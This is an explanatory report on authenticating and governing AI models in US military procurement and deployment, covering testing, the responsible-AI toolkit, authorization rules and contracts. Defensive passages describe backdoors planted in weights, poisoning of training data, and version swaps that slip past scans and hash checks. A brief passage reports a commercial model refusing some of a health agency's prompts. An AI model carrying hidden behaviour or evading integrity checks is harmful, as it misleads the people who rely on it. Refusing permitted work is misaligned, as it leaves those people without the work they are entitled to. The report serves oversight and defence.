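# Authentication and governance of AI models in military procurement and deployment

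## What it means to authenticate an AI model for military use

Authenticating an AI model means establishing that it is the model its supplier says it is, that it comes from that supplier, and that nobody has altered it without approval. Militaries have to combine this with governance, which means deciding who may admit a model to a network, change it, use it, suspend it or withdraw it, and recording those decisions. Most public documents on authentication or governance are American. The US Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon, and renamed the Department of War by the present administration) had roughly 80,000 users of generative AI in early 2025 and 1.7 million by September 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) attributes both figures to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary. Present users have commercial products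 rather than the "homebrew, bespoke models" from military laboratories that the earlier users had.

A company trains a general-purpose model for the public and sells a version to the military. Engineers copy it to a classified network, perhaps one with no connection to the internet. A contractor trains it further on military documents, an office writes standing instructions for its own analysts, and some months later the company ships a successor. Somebody will have tested the model at one or more of these points, but an analyst who types in a question cannot easily tell whether the system answering is the one that was tested.

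(Since September 2026 US federal documents have called AI "Super Intelligence", on the orders of the White House. The plain "AI" covers the same ground here.)

### Four questions in one word

People use "authentication" for at least four different questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others wide open.

Authenticating a model includes checking that the files received match what the supplier sent, bit for bit. The files consist mostly of the model's weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training that largely determine how the model behaves. Engineers can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and check the supplier's digital signature on it. This gives a definite yes or no answer, which the other parts of authentication cannot.

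*Is the intended model the one running?* Correct files in storage don't guarantee that a server has loaded them. The server might run last year's version or pass the query to another model while the screen shows the same name. The technical remedy is attestation, signed evidence from the hardware about what a machine is running. The exact version matters even when the name is right. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency had the general commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, the version for government work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence.

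*Does the model behave as assessed?* A file can match its hash and still carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody planted and that appears only when a chosen condition is met. The hash ties the file to whatever the supplier signed, including any faults. Checking the model's behaviour requires examining the model itself, which in practice mostly means testing it on a sample of the inputs it will meet. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, treat exhaustive testing as infeasible for systems whose behaviour varies with inputs and operating conditions. Testing can therefore give only a degree of confidence that the model behaves as assessed.

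*Do the people changing or using the model have the authority to?* An engineer who has a password but not permission can alter a model that has passed every test, and a unit can use it for a task nobody approved. The evidence of authority is outside the model, in access lists, logs and contracts. It appears to be patchy at present, judging by a Senate bill from October 2026 that would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

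### Why an assessment goes out of date

Testers examine one configuration of weights, instructions and surrounding software. A change to any of these can alter the output, but only changes to the weights show up in the weight files.

Fine-tuning is the most obvious way to change a finished model. It means training the model further on a smaller body of data, such as intelligence reports or maintenance manuals, and it either changes the weights or adds a small extra set beside them. Because the model uses the same weights for every task, training on one subject can change its answers on another, so retesting only the subject of the new data isn't enough. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) ordered its components to list their data holdings, at all classification levels, for use with AI, so there will be plenty of material for fine-tuning.

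A system prompt is text that an operator places ahead of every conversation to set the model's role, its limits and the tools available to it. Editing one takes seconds and does not change the weights, so the hash of the weight files still matches. For example, testers might find that a model declines to identify a vehicle from a blurred photograph. If an operator later adds a line telling the model always to give a best estimate, it may well name a vehicle, and the test result, though correct at the time, would no longer describe the system in use.

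Authentication also has to cover the software around the model, including the program that loads the weights, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the search tool that fetches documents for the model. Ron Wilcom, of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, gives an example in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*. An AI system indexes documents at several levels of classification, and the search tool retrieves one above the analyst's clearance. The analyst sees only a summary of the document, but that still leaks classified information. A new index or a faulty access filter would be enough to cause this, even if the model itself had not changed.

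A deployed model's performance can decline while its weights stay the same, because missions, equipment and adversaries change. For example, a model that did well on last year's imagery may do worse on this year's. A hash cannot detect this decline because the file has not changed. This explains why two sources that seem to disagree are compatible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took it as undisputed that deployed Claude models are static and cannot degrade or change by themselves. Lugo and Davis list drift among the main ways in which AI differs from ordinary software, and conclude that models need continuing monitoring, retraining and revalidation.

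Users add a further layer when they deploy agents, which are models given instructions and tools for carrying out a task in several steps. By May 2026 Pentagon personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. If each agent has its own instructions, approval of the underlying model covers only part of what people are running. Most agents are presumably harmless, since the platform is used mainly for office work, but there are probably too many to assess one by one.

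### Who holds the model

How far a military can answer the four questions for itself depends on who runs the model, and there are two quite different arrangements.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes authentication run by the vendor. In February 2026, the company agreed to deploy its models on classified systems only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. It keeps full discretion over the safeguards around the model, which it calls the safety stack, and it runs and updates the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government on site. OpenAI argues that this arrangement lets it verify for itself that the military isn't using its models for purposes such as mass domestic surveillance or directing autonomous weapons.

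Claude Gov works in nearly the opposite way. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and has no further part in deployment. It cannot access, alter or shut down the model afterwards, or see the prompts. One monitoring safeguard gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. Anthropic's ban on certain uses is a contract term that it has no technical means to enforce.

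Neither arrangement is clearly safer. A government that holds the weights can compute their hashes itself at any time. With a vendor-run model, it has to trust the vendor's statements or get evidence from the vendor's hardware. A vendor that updates its classifiers also changes the system the military tested, even if it has a good reason for the update. But a vendor that monitors its own system can notice faults and misuse and fix them quickly. When the government holds the model, nobody outside can see faults or misuse, and an old version stays in use until somebody replaces it. Wilcom describes a "parity gap" in which commercial clouds get new AI services and their security improvements much earlier than government cloud regions do.

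The difference also determines how much a rule on vendor changes restricts a vendor. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires companies to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The rule would have little effect on a vendor in Anthropic's position, which can do almost none of these things anyway, but it could affect the everyday work of a vendor that updates its own classifiers.

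In practice the distinction is less clear, because a third party is often involved. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, so the company holding the model files may be a cloud provider that neither trained the model nor gives the orders.

### One model from purchase to removal

Claude Gov's path through the Pentagon is better documented than any other model's because of a lawsuit. Unless otherwise cited, the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

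The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had separately vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. That vetting concerned the firm and provided little information about any particular set of model weights. A program office buying custom software that includes AI commonly follows the Software Acquisition Pathway, which Lugo and Davis describe. The office writes its acquisition, test, cybersecurity and product-support strategies before it begins building and delivering the software in rapid cycles.

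At intake, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations before the model goes into operational use. They give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, but it responds to feedback and requests.

An official approves a system for use on a government network by granting an authorization to operate, formally accepting the security risk of running it. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing arm, authorised Claude for cloud use under FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security. The authorisation covered unclassified and controlled unclassified information.

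Deployment gave users access to the model through partner platforms and through products that defence contractors built with it. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov since March 2025, before either the June authorisation or the July agreement, so the stages are better read as necessary tasks than as a chronological sequence.

To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than patch it like ordinary software. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model afresh before approving it. This is about the strongest control in the whole sequence, since new weights can't be introduced as a minor revision. A new system prompt or search filter on the government's side does not have to go through the same testing and approval.

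In March 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer told components to remove the company's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to strike them from procurement lists. Allowing that long to remove software officially designated a risk suggests that a model is hard to remove once other systems rely on it. The court held the designation unlawful in August.

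### How much now depends on commercial models

The $200 million agreement with Anthropic was one of four. OpenAI got the first in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI got theirs in July. The often-quoted total of $800 million is a ceiling that the Pentagon would reach only if the CDAO exercised every option on all four contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

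GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Its potential users are more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three models have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

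On 9 February, OpenAI announced its plan to bring ChatGPT to the military's platform in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that approval came after "months of security testing". Yet in January Hegseth had ordered that the latest frontier models, the most capable on the market, reach the troops within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Perhaps a successor to a model already on the platform can be approved faster than a newcomer. If not, the military will have to shorten the testing or relax the deadline.

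GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users in May. Of Mazol's 1.7 million users in September, about half a million used it nearly every day. A larger figure circulated the same week, which Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributes to a top Pentagon official. If both figures count the same thing, they can't both be right, because the platform can't have had more users in one week than it has ever had in total. The lower figure is safer to quote.

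On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic, by then in open dispute with the department, was not among them. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

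The public knows very little about the terms. US Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July to ask for the contract language. She also asked how the department picks a model for a given use and what internal testing it does to compare the accuracy of different providers' models. Her letter notes that one of the eight companies, Reflection, had not yet released any model publicly. Outsiders therefore had no Reflection model to examine when the Pentagon agreed to put the company's technology on secret networks.

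### No single standard

No single standard covers all four questions. Lugo and Davis list twenty documents that a Pentagon program office may need when it buys software, of which only five are specifically about AI. They traced an invented AI program through the planning stage, alongside an ordinary software program, and looked for guidance at each point where the office must write or decide something. The guidance covered cybersecurity and modular delivery well. Instructions on training data, tracing a model's history, when to retrain and handling drift were weak or missing in the core guidance, and supplementary documents filled only some of the gaps. Because this was an exercise on paper, it doesn't show what offices actually do. A careful office might manage fine, but it would be relying on its own reading of the rules, and another office might read them differently.

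Existing measures are spread across signing tools, test programmes, contracts and statutes. They can be compared by what each one checks, what evidence it uses, who does the checking, and what happens after a failure. The intake tests for Claude Gov check the model's behaviour by comparing it with baselines and human responses. The cloud providers and the Pentagon run the tests, and a model that fails presumably doesn't get approved. Anthropic's usage policy is much weaker by these criteria. It limits what the military may do with the model, but the company cannot see the prompts that would reveal a breach, and if it learned of one some other way, its only recourse would be the contract.

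## The Pentagon's responsible-AI principles and toolkit

In February 2020, Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI, the Pentagon's best-known statement on the subject. They say the department's AI is to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had proposed an almost identical list after consulting experts from government, universities and business for more than a year, according to GovCIO's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*.

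"Responsible" means that people exercise judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they build and use. "Equitable" commits the department to deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the system and that an auditor could follow its methods, data sources and documentation. "Reliable" means that the system has well-defined uses, and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its service life. "Governable" mostly concerns control after deployment. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in the Associated Press article *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways.

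"Responsible AI" is the department's name for its whole approach to carrying out the principles. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, traces how the approach developed. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed the principles and added six "tenets" for applying them. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 tasks. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the department's components, such as the armed services and defence agencies, do most of the implementing.

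### Filling in the toolkit

The Responsible AI Toolkit turns the principles into a long questionnaire for a project team. The CDAO calls it a "self-evaluation resource", and teams use it voluntarily. Program managers, developers, acquisition staff, lawyers and end users can contribute. For each question, a matrix shows who is responsible for the answer, who is accountable, and whom to consult or inform, so a program manager doesn't need to know everything about the program.

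CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* groups responsible AI (RAI) work into six activities under the acronym SHIELD. The team sets foundations, turns them into measurable requirements, improves the system, evaluates its status, logs the team's work and monitors for problems. The team returns to these activities at successive stages of the project.

For example, an Army engineering office might want to buy a commercial model that spots damaged bridges in aerial photographs. During intake and ideation, the first two stages, the team would work out which laws, policies and ethical rules apply and write its first statements of concern, which are short factual descriptions of a risk. One might be that the model could miss damage on snow-covered bridges.

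At the assessment stage, the CDAO asks how the team will measure errors and which kind of error is worse. Missing a broken bridge is presumably worse than flagging a sound one. The team explains how the training photographs were collected and labelled, whether any class of bridge is underrepresented, who has access to the data, and what record exists of changes to it. The team also has to say whether it can stop the system or roll it back to an earlier state, and whether the job needs AI at all. If a concern remains, the team goes back to intake and ideation.

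By this point the team should have a worksheet of statements of concern, an impact assessment and a data card, which summarises where the data came from and what is wrong with it. The team can also draw on a list of more than 70 tools for reducing risks, most of them open-source. The CDAO doesn't endorse the tools by listing them, and the team must still take each one through the normal software approval process. The bridge system needs separate security approval.

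Once the model is in service, the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, a web form, calls for continuous testing and for procedures to detect drift, misuse and decline in users' own skills. The team plans how to roll out updates, deactivate the system if it misbehaves, and eventually retire it. It sends lessons learned to a use-case repository and near misses to an incident repository. The CDAO recommends returning to the form throughout the project, and the team can export its answers as a PDF or JSON file.

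A conscientious team would produce a useful record, but most of the people answering the questions want the project to go ahead.

In December 2024, the CDAO released a second version of the toolkit, for generative AI, to put an earlier memorandum on guardrails into practice (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). A team adopting a chatbot would probably start with that version. The bridge model only classifies images, so the original version fits it better.

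### Whether they are still in force

The department has withdrawn neither the principles nor the toolkit. CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a page on the department's AI website, still presents both and states that the department does not develop or deploy AI inconsistent with the principles. The toolkit's own page now calls them the "DoW AI Ethical Principles", so somebody has updated it since the department took its new name. However, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill defines the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", which suggests that its drafters thought the department might rewrite them.

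In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, describes the six tenets as a memo that the department has signalled people should implement, which is weaker than a department instruction. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, one from each of ten components. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim on the department's website. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects can't represent the 378 AI use cases the department reported in February 2026.

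As of February 2026, the CDAO had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible-AI staff, who are supposed to help these projects. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report, adds that the department's responsible-AI coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 pieces of work were still incomplete in April 2026. The department agreed with GAO that it should give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but it had done neither by 22 October.

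A Marine Corps respondent also told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This fits the CDAO's description of the toolkit as available only at Impact Levels 2 and 5, both for unclassified data. The May 2026 agreements put commercial models on secret networks, where teams apparently can't use the toolkit.

### What "responsible" came to mean in 2026

In a section of his 9 January 2026 memorandum headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The section mentions none of the five principles. The Department of War bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and requires models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity as a primary criterion in buying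 models. He gave acquisition officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He also required the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

Responsible AI had mostly meant limits the department placed on itself until the memorandum used the term largely to mean the absence of limits placed by vendors. The two meanings are compatible in principle, since the department could reject vendors' restrictions and still apply its own, and GAO reports both definitions. The memorandum also indirectly weakens the department's own limits by creating a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The principles and tenets come from memoranda, so the board could presumably waive a requirement based only on them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for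 the board and has also overseen the CDAO since August 2025.

The memorandum's list of "blockers" to eliminate names security authorisations, testing and certification, and ends with a catch-all for other policies that slow fielding. It does not name ethics, so Defense One (2026) went a little beyond the text when it counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers.

The equitable principle is probably the most vulnerable of the five. In a speech three days after the memorandum, Hegseth said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to *hegseth vows to purge woke influences from military ai development* (2026). He was attacking diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, but the toolkit's questions about bias cover much more, including engineering faults such as a shortage of photographs of snow-covered bridges. If a team skipped those questions because of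 the speech, its bridge detector would be less accurate.

The department extended the new meaning to contracts in October. On the 20th, John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders guidance for carrying out a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump's 'truth-seeking'* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's two principles for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

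Tenaglia attached three templates. The office that needs the model uses the first to select which transparency requirements will apply. The second is wording for solicitations that lists the documents vendors must submit as proof of compliance, and the third is wording for the contract. Compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, but offices can adapt the templates to the context and risk of each purchase.

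A vendor therefore has to document its model's compliance as a formal part of its proposal, in enough detail for the Pentagon to judge it. According to an attachment to the guidance, the available information will vary, with more of it coming from sources close to the original developer. A reseller may have little to offer. The documents are also useful only to the extent that they can be tied to the version of the model the vendor delivers, which requires authentication.

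### How authentication differs

| | Responsible AI | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether an AI system is suitable, lawful and ethical for a task | Establish that the model in use is the one assessed, without unapproved changes |
| Assumed threat | Mainly mistakes: poor data, bad design, drift, careless use | Tampering, substitution and undisclosed changes, including by the supplier |
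| Evidence | Written answers, performance measures, data cards, impact assessments | Hashes, signatures, attestation, access records, tests for hidden behaviour |
| Enforcement | Mostly the project team's own diligence; since October 2026, also contract terms on neutrality | A failed check can stop a model from loading, if somebody has set the system up to do so |

The most important difference between the toolkit and authentication is the threat each assumes. The toolkit includes some questions about adversaries, such as whether oddities in the data could come from deliberate interference. But it depends on honest and well-informed answers, and someone who had tampered with a model could easily fill in the whole form. Authentication is meant to work even when a person in the chain is lying or has made an undetected mistake.

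Authentication is not always the stricter practice, though. A hash has no effect if nobody checks it, while a difficult question about training data, raised at the right meeting, might stop a bad purchase.

### A new version under the same name

Suppose the bridge model passes its review in March, after the team tests it on photographs of snow-covered bridges and finds it good enough. The vendor runs the model on its own servers, and in June it replaces it with a new version under the same name and web address. The new version is slightly better overall but much worse in snow.

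Continuous testing is the CDAO's most promising requirement here. The team checks a sample of the model's answers each month, and through the summer the results hold steady or improve. When the first snow falls in December, the model begins to miss broken bridges. The team notices the problem six months late and may well blame the weather or ordinary drift, because it believes it is still using the model it tested in March.

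The toolkit also calls for a procedure for rolling out updates. That would help if the vendor announced the change, but the follow-up question is about risky downtime, which a smooth replacement doesn't cause. Another question is whether the team has a plan to redo its assessments after certain changes, such as new functions, drift or training data outside the scope of the original. The list doesn't name a replacement model, but it ends in "etc.", and a careful team would include one. The team also can't easily tell whether the vendor used new training data. An Air Force respondent complained to GAO that industry's proprietary models lacked transparency on such points.

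Other questions would not reveal the replacement. The answers on data provenance date from March and describe the old model. The team may have a good plan for rolling back, but the vendor might no longer offer the old version. One item is to make sure that models are retrained often enough to stay relevant, so the team could record the replacement as a success.

The rules are firmer for weapons. The toolkit quotes Pentagon policy that an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms take it beyond what the reviewers approved, but this still depends on someone knowing about the change.

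A simple signature check would not catch the replacement, because the vendor made and signed the new version. The team would need to have recorded the hash of the March version and to compare it with the hash of whatever is running now. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the team would have to rely on attestation or the vendor's word. The team would learn from the comparison in June that the model had changed, but not how the new version handles snow. To find that out, it would have to return to its statements of concern and repeat the tests, so hash comparison and repeated testing are most useful together.

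This is likely to come up often, because Hegseth's memorandum makes the 30-day deadline for deploying new releases a primary criterion for buying models.

### Whether procurement could do the whole job

There is a serious case for leaving this to the purchasing process. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that procurement can put commitments to responsible AI into practice if states deliberately structure it that way. They draw on policy documents, research literature, interviews with officials and other experts, and a closed workshop. They recommend that a military write its principles into explicit, testable requirements before it invites bids. The contract then specifies what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures.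 They also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing protocols, so that companies can design for these requirements from the start.

A sceptic could use their work to argue against authentication, though they don't do so themselves. A contract can require a supplier to hand over hashes, give notice of every new version and keep old ones available. If it does, a separate authentication layer would need staff the department doesn't have to repeat work that contracting officers already do. It might also draw attention away from harder questions, such as whether a particular use is lawful, which take expert judgment and often leave doubt. Because checking a hash is quick and gives a clear answer, a busy office could easily come to treat a verified model as an approved one.

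The October guidance is good evidence for the first half of this argument. The White House's neutrality principles went from an executive order to contract templates in about fifteen months, while nearly half of the 2022 plan for the ethical principles was unfinished after almost four years, though writing templates is easier than building tools and training staff. But the current leadership chooses which commitments go into procurement, and in October it chose truth-seeking and neutrality. The Pentagon is also poorly placed to use experience to improve its contracts. In a separate review, GAO found that defence officials were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases because no policy required it. An office that writes a good clause on testing may therefore have no regular way to share it.

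The argument fails on detection. Even with a perfect clause requiring notice of new versions, the bridge office would have learned of a breach only if the vendor admitted it or something went visibly wrong. A contract also doesn't bind an intruder. Goussac and Boulanin say that procurement authorities need an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and one such claim is that the model is the one the buyer assessed. They recommend accountability at each decision point in an iterative purchase, but a buyer who doesn't know the model has been replaced has no decision to make. Their report also covers only AI for military operations, not the office and support uses that make up most of what people do on GenAI.mil.

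The worry that authentication will displace legal and ethical review is better founded. Authentication can't show that a use is lawful, and "any lawful use" contracts leave that question largely to the department. With only three of ten responsible-AI posts filled, a new technical programme could plausibly take money and attention that the review needs. The sensible response is to keep decisions about authenticity and lawfulness separate, so that nobody can offer a matching hash as proof that a use is lawful.

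Much of the duplication is avoidable, because the two practices overlap mainly on two of the five principles, traceability and governability. Traceability already calls for auditable records of data and methods. If the team adds the hash of the assessed version to its data card, the card identifies a specific version of the model and not just a product. Governability already calls for a way to deactivate a system. The toolkit adds rolling it back, which is only possible if a known good version still exists and the team can recognise it. For a vendor-run model, the contract would have to require the vendor to keep that version available. Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to settle this kind of term before they sign.

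## How the Pentagon approves and tests AI systems

A computer system needs an authorization to operate (ATO) before anyone can use it on a Pentagon network, whether or not it contains AI. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) is the binding instruction for getting one, through a procedure called the Risk Management Framework (RMF). A separate scheme, CMMC, covers contractors' own networks. The RMF treats a system as hardware, software and connections inside a boundary, which suits a payroll database better than a model that its supplier replaces every few months.

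### From preparation to monitoring

Suppose the Army engineering office with the bridge-damage model wants to run it on its own server. The office first prepares by naming the people responsible and working out what information the system will handle and for how long. It then categorises the system by how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The bridge model might rate low on confidentiality, since bridges are in plain view, but higher on integrity, because a wrong answer could send a convoy onto a damaged bridge.

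The office uses the category to select a baseline of security controls from CNSSI 1253, a catalogue for national security systems. A control is a single requirement, such as limiting who can change the software. The office can tailor the baseline if it documents each deviation in its security plan. Engineers implement the controls and an assessor checks them. The office then sends an authorizing official a package with the evidence and a list of weaknesses it still has to fix. The official can refuse the ATO, grant it, or grant it with conditions. Monitoring, the seventh and last step, continues for as long as the system runs and includes a review of the controls at least once a year.

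Each part of the department sets its own tolerance for risk, so two careful officials could reach different decisions on the same package. Under a practice called reciprocity, an official elsewhere can reuse the evidence instead of repeating the tests, but still has to check that the evidence fits the new use.

The RMF has an official successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Department of War (2025) announced in September 2025. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes it as a replacement for the old framework, which the Pentagon had vowed for months to "blow up". The change looks smaller on the official chart, the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, which groups the same seven steps into five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. An official must still authorise the system, now during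 onboarding, but the department wants more automation and continuous monitoring around that decision.

### What the department added for AI

The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is the main attempt to fit AI into this procedure. The current version, published ten weeks before the new construct, follows the RMF.

The guide separates an AI model from the infrastructure layer that hosts it, which consists of servers, storage, networks and security monitoring. The infrastructure needs an ATO, but the model does not need a separate one. Instead, a team puts the model through a procedure called Assess Only and adds the results to the infrastructure's package. The results cover where the model came from, how its developers trained it, what has changed since, and what the scans and tests found. The team should also supply a software bill of materials,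 which lists the software's components.

This division is sensible, since one server may host several models and a file of weights can do nothing by itself. But it means the ATO covers less than its name suggests. Under the guide, "authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance", although they should consider performance figures in their decisions. An official could properly approve the bridge system even if its model were mediocre at finding broken bridges.

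Much of the advice on data concerns poisoning. An attacker with access to the training environment could plant a backdoor by adding false examples, relabeling real ones or interfering with the learning process. The department wants teams to start a data security plan before they buy anything, and to document where the data came from and how reliable it is. It also wants them to consider aggregation, the risk that harmless records become sensitive when combined.

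Engineers scan the model, fix what they find, and test it again. If administrators later fix the servers or applications it runs on, the engineers need to retest the model in case the repair has affected its answers. The scans look largely for known software flaws, such as outdated libraries. They may miss a backdoor in the weights because it would not be in any catalogue of known flaws.

Infrastructure requirements depend on where the model runs. A model on an office's own server must go through the full RMF. A model in the cloud must meet the department's cloud security requirements, and a commercial service with FedRAMP approval automatically qualifies only for public information. Weapons must go through the full RMF and comply with the directive on autonomy. A system that exchanges data with systems outside its boundary needs a written agreement on the connection, partly so that network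 defenders don't mistake the AI's activity for an attack.

Once the system is operating, staff watch for drift, floods of junk data, and queries designed to make monitoring too expensive. An official can accept the risk of not monitoring a system but must justify the decision in writing. The department left some of the most important numbers open, and the CDAO and the system's owners "will likely need" to settle how often to check performance and how much decline to allow. When the system is retired, the team must dispose of the weights and test results as well as the servers.

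### Controls on integrity, provenance and change

The biggest change in the 2025 version was a set of controls for assessing models. Several amount to authentication, though they aren't called that. The last column gives a plain-language interpretation of each control.

| Control and its name | Applies to | Stage at which the guide lists it | Meaning for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-4, "Provenance" | Model | Design and purchase | Record where it came from and what has happened to it since |
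| SR-4(3), "Validate as Genuine and Note Altered" | Model | Design and purchase | Check that the delivered model is the real one, unaltered |
| SR-9, "Tamper Resistance and Detection" | Model | Design and purchase | Make tampering difficult and noticeable |
| SI-7, "Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity" | Both layers | Development | Detect unauthorised changes to the files |
| CM-3, "Configuration Change Control" | Both layers | Development | Review, approve and record each change |
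| CM-5(4), "Dual Authorization" | Both layers | Development | Require two people to approve a chosen change |
| CM-2(3), "Retention of Previous Configurations" | Both layers | Development and use | Keep an earlier version to return to |

The priorities for a system in use include neither SI-7 nor CM-3, even though an unapproved change would do the most harm at that stage. They do include general monitoring and restrictions on who can make changes. The department recommends SI-7(15), on authenticating code before installation, for models. It recommends SI-7(6), which calls for cryptographic means of detecting changes, for the infrastructure but not for the model. A team that followed the lists literally might verify a model's signature when it arrived and never check the files again.

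All these lists are advice. The department calls the guide's contents "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets teams choose the controls that are appropriate and feasible. The binding rules come from older policies that the guide cites. These require a system to have a current ATO, and its owner to categorise it, use controls from CNSSI 1253, include the model's assessment in the package, and monitor the result. A recommended control can also become compulsory if it belongs to the baseline for the system's category and the office hasn't documented a reason to drop it. Dual approval of changes might therefore be compulsory for one office and optional for another.

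The guide is not retroactive. Offices with systems already running should apply it when they update them, "where feasible", and in their annual reviews.

### Where the buying rules fall short

A program office makes many of its decisions about testing and updates well before it seeks an authorization to operate (ATO). Lugo and Davis used policy scenario analysis to examine that earlier stage, with two invented programs. The AI program combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and it must run in the field with poor network connections. The comparison program plans fuel-efficient flights from aircraft data, weather reports and airspace restrictions.

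Both programs face the same five tasks: obtaining data and the rights to it, planning tests, securing and tracing each release, maintaining the system, and keeping people in control of it. Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on each task as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting program, the guidance was explicit only on testing, and only because the CDAO had issued supplementary advice on AI. It was partial on the other four tasks. For the flight planner, the ordinary guidance was generally sufficient on all five, so the weaknesses seem to come from AI's particular needs rather than from poor software rules in general.

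The most important gap for authentication is that the rules don't clearly require an office to link each fielded version of a model to the data, training settings, weights and software that produced it. Without those links, if a targeting system began to recommend the wrong targets, the office might be unable to tell whether a poisoned dataset or a hacked server was the cause, or to find an earlier version it could safely restore.

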